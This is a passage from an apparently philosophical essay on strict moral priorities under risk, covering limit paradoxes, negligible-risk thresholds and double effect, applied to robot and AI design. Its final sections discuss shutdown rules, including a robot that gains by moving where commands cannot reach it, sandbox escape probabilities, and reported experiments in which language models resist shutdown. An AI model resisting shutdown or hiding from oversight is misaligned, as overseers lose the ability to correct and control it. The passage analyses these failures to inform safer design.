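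A limit seems the obvious choice, but it gives inconsistent advice about combinations. Suppose two independent acts each have a 3 per cent chance of killing an innocent person, and each would do enough good to justify a risk below the limit. Each act is permissible whether or not the agent does the other. But the chance that at least one of them kills an innocent person is

1 − 0.97² = 0.0591,

or 5.91 per cent, so doing both is forbidden. With a hundred such acts, the chance is over 95 per cent. Huemer thinks this violates a plausible principle, that two independent acts which are each right can't be wrong together.

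Duties to promote something lead to the reverse problem. Suppose a donor must support art whenever the chance of a masterpiece exceeds 5 per cent, and otherwise should help the poor. If two artists each have a 3 per cent chance of producing a masterpiece, it is a mistake to support either one alone, but the donor is required to support both because their combined chance exceeds 5 per cent.

One response is to apply the limit to the whole series of acts, so that the first act uses up part of the allowance. Huemer tests this on criminal trials. Suppose courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below 1 in 20,000, which is a thousand times stricter than the 5 per cent limit. A million convictions close to that standard would still punish about 50 innocent people. To keep the chance of even one wrongful conviction among them below 5 per cent, courts could convict only when the chance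 of innocence was at most about 1 in 20 million.

It is also unclear whose acts belong to the series. If all juries share one allowance, each conviction makes the next harder to justify. If each jury has its own, a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence might need 99 per cent certainty next time, while a new jury needs only 95 per cent.

The designer of a fleet has the same difficulty. If each of 10,000 robots is allowed a 5 per cent chance per year of injuring someone, about 500 of them will do so each year. If the 5 per cent limit applies to the whole fleet, each robot is allowed a chance of only about 5 in a million, and that limit shrinks as the company buys more robots. The designer may overlook this choice when testing each action separately, but at least has to make it explicitly when ranking policies for the whole fleet.

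Another response is to limit the risk to each person. Huemer's counterexample is a soldier with three ways to end a just war, all of which would save far more lives than they cost:

| Tactic | Highest risk to any one innocent person | Expected innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.101 |
| Bomb a building with 500 people, who are either all civilians or all soldiers | 10% | 50 |
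| Destroy one of ten cities of a million civilians, chosen at random | 10% | 1,000,000 |

A limit of 10 per cent on the risk to each person forbids a soldier to shoot one man but allows him to destroy a random city. If those are his only options, the rule requires him to destroy the city. The same could happen with a robot whose designer limits the risk to each pedestrian, because the robot could meet the limit by spreading a much larger total risk over more people.

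Huemer's solution is to replace strict priority with a finite weight. If a violation that is sure to happen has weight W, a 3 per cent chance of one has weight 0.03W. If two acts each carry that risk and each do more than 0.03W of good, together they do more than 0.06W of good, so doing both is also justified. W can still be so large that a benefit outweighs a violation only in extreme circumstances.

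The paradox is an objection to limits, though, not to strict priority as Hausner's axioms define it. A robot that ranks plans by expected injuries first would reject both acts that carry a 3 per cent risk, separately and together, as long as doing nothing is safer. Strict priority and a finite weight both satisfy independence and give consistent results here, but strict priority is open to the objection that it forbids so much.

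### Ignoring negligible risks

Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that strict priorities can guide decisions under risk using some overlooked tools from decision theory. According to Smith, one of these tools is to leave sufficiently improbable outcomes out of the decision model. The threshold may depend on the moral stakes and the time available to decide.

If the threshold for ignoring a risk of death is 2 in 100 million, someone may drive to the pharmacy, because the drive has a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a death. Killing someone is still wrong, however many headaches that would prevent. Many people hold both views, and neither strict priority alone nor a finite weight can account for both.

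Smith prefers to keep improbable outcomes in the model and ignore them only when calculating expected utilities. The reason is that new evidence can make an outcome too probable to ignore. Suppose a robot assigns these probabilities to a stretch of pavement:

| | Before | After the camera detects an object |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99% | 0 |
| A litter bin | 0.99% | 99% |
| A child | 0.01% | 1% |

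With a threshold of 0.1 per cent, the robot at first ignores the possibility of a child. Once the camera detects an object, the probability of a child rises well above the threshold. If the designer had deleted that possibility from the model, the robot would now assign probability 1 to the object being a litter bin.

A harder problem is that whether an outcome falls below the threshold depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose someone with a headache is offered a pill from a pile of 100 million, one of which is poisoned. (Smith uses 10 million, which is too few for the stated threshold.) If we describe the outcomes as "poisoned" and "harmless", the chance of poisoning is below the threshold, so it is permissible to hand over a pill. But if we describe the outcomes by which pill the person gets, each has a 1 in 100 million chance and falls below the threshold, and ignoring them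 all leaves nothing to base a decision on. In the same way, a designer could exclude a 50 per cent chance of death from the decision by dividing it into enough separate outcomes.

Smith proposes ignoring risks because they are abnormal, not because they are improbable. A fatal crash on a short drive would presumably be abnormal, while drawing the poisoned pill is no more abnormal than drawing any other. A person could then ignore the risk of the crash but not the risk of the pill, even though the two are equally probable. This may suit someone deciding about one drive, but it seems less suitable for a company planning 100 million drives. The company should expect about one death and ought to plan for it, however abnormal each crash would be.

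Ignoring small risks also brings back Huemer's problem. With the same threshold, two independent risks of 1.5 in 100 million are negligible separately but not together. Lee-Stronach's later paper *Morality, Uncertainty* distinguishes several kinds of moral theory that the debate had treated as one, and proves possibility and impossibility results about them.

### Rules about the agent's own acts

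A strict priority for safety is easier to defend if it covers what the agent does instead of everything that might happen. One version of the doctrine of double effect always forbids harming innocent people intentionally but sometimes permits harming them as a foreseen side effect. A pilot who bombs a military target may not know whether civilians will die, but may be sure of not intending their deaths.

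Jackson and Smith doubt that people can be completely certain of their own intentions. Huemer considers it a more serious objection that someone may fully intend to harm a particular person without knowing whether that person is innocent. The theory must then specify how likely innocence has to be.

Tenenbaum, in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, rejects the assumption that a prohibition under risk is a value multiplied by a probability. When people can't know that a certain act is in their power, they have different actions available, not just a riskier version of the same choice. On this view, shooting a skier who may be innocent is a different act from knowingly shooting an innocent one, and we have to judge it separately. This explains why a strict rule against knowing violations needn't extend to every small risk. But it leaves open which risky acts are wrong, which is what a designer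 most needs to know.

For a robot, the designer can write a rule about the state of its own software, such as "never accelerate while the detector reports a person within stopping distance". If the controls work, the robot can obey this rule with certainty. Many plans then tie on the first number, so the second one has plenty to do. A finite penalty can cover the remaining risk of injury, which gives each trajectory the pair

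(−rule violations, −minutes − M × injuries).

A robot with this utility can fetch the coffee, because it expects no rule violations whether it goes or stays. It drives more carefully if M is larger, and no saving in time can justify breaking the rule.

Someone must still set a threshold, because a detector usually produces a degree of confidence. They must decide, for example, whether a 30 per cent chance that a shape is a person counts as a report. But this threshold is in a component that engineers can test separately, and a mistake there is less serious because the finite penalty still discourages the robot from driving at shapes just below the threshold.

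Clear commands also suit a strict rule, and Benavoli and colleagues recommend strict priority for shutdown commands for this reason. The wording of the rule still matters. Suppose a robot has a one-in-a-million chance of missing a command if it enters a basement. If its first priority is to obey every command people send, it can never deliver to a basement. If that priority covers only commands it receives, the risk of missing one doesn't count against entering the basement, and the robot may even gain by working where no command can reach it.

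One solution is to require the robot to stop whenever it loses the signal. It could then deliver to basements with good reception and would gain nothing by hiding. Benavoli and colleagues make the similar but more general point that strict constraints can work in less certain settings if infrastructure around the system can bring it to a safe state.

Shakerinava and colleagues consider strict priority appropriate only when objectives cannot be traded off, and they concede that this may be less common in practice. Their suggested applications include keeping an AI system inside a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and restricting its influence. These are narrow limits on what a system may do, like the rule about the detector, and they avoid the objection about driving better than "prevent all injuries" does. But a sandbox can have flaws that nobody knows about, so if a designer writes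 the rule in terms of the probability of escape, tiny differences in that probability will again override everything else.

### Priorities in language models

Language model developers already rank some instructions above others. A system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions, usually takes precedence over what a user types. Benavoli and colleagues suggest making this priority strict, with "comply with shutdown" and "do not kill" at the top.

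Current training doesn't guarantee even an ordinary priority. In their shutdown experiments, Schlatter and others put the instruction to allow shutdown either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Most models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction was in the system prompt, where it should have carried more weight.

Benavoli and colleagues explain why a model might fail to learn such a priority from human preferences. Suppose people compare pairs of outcomes in which the robot either stays on or shuts down, but the data do not record what the person had commanded. The robot will learn whichever preference is more common. If most examples favour staying on, it will resist shutdown even when asked to shut down, and if most favour shutting down, it will try to cause a shutdown when nobody wants one. Recording the command helps only if there are enough examples to show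 that it matters in the same way for every task.

They therefore recommend building the priority for shutdown into the utility and learning only the value of the tasks from data. This seems right for any strict priority, since no finite set of examples can distinguish it from a large finite penalty.
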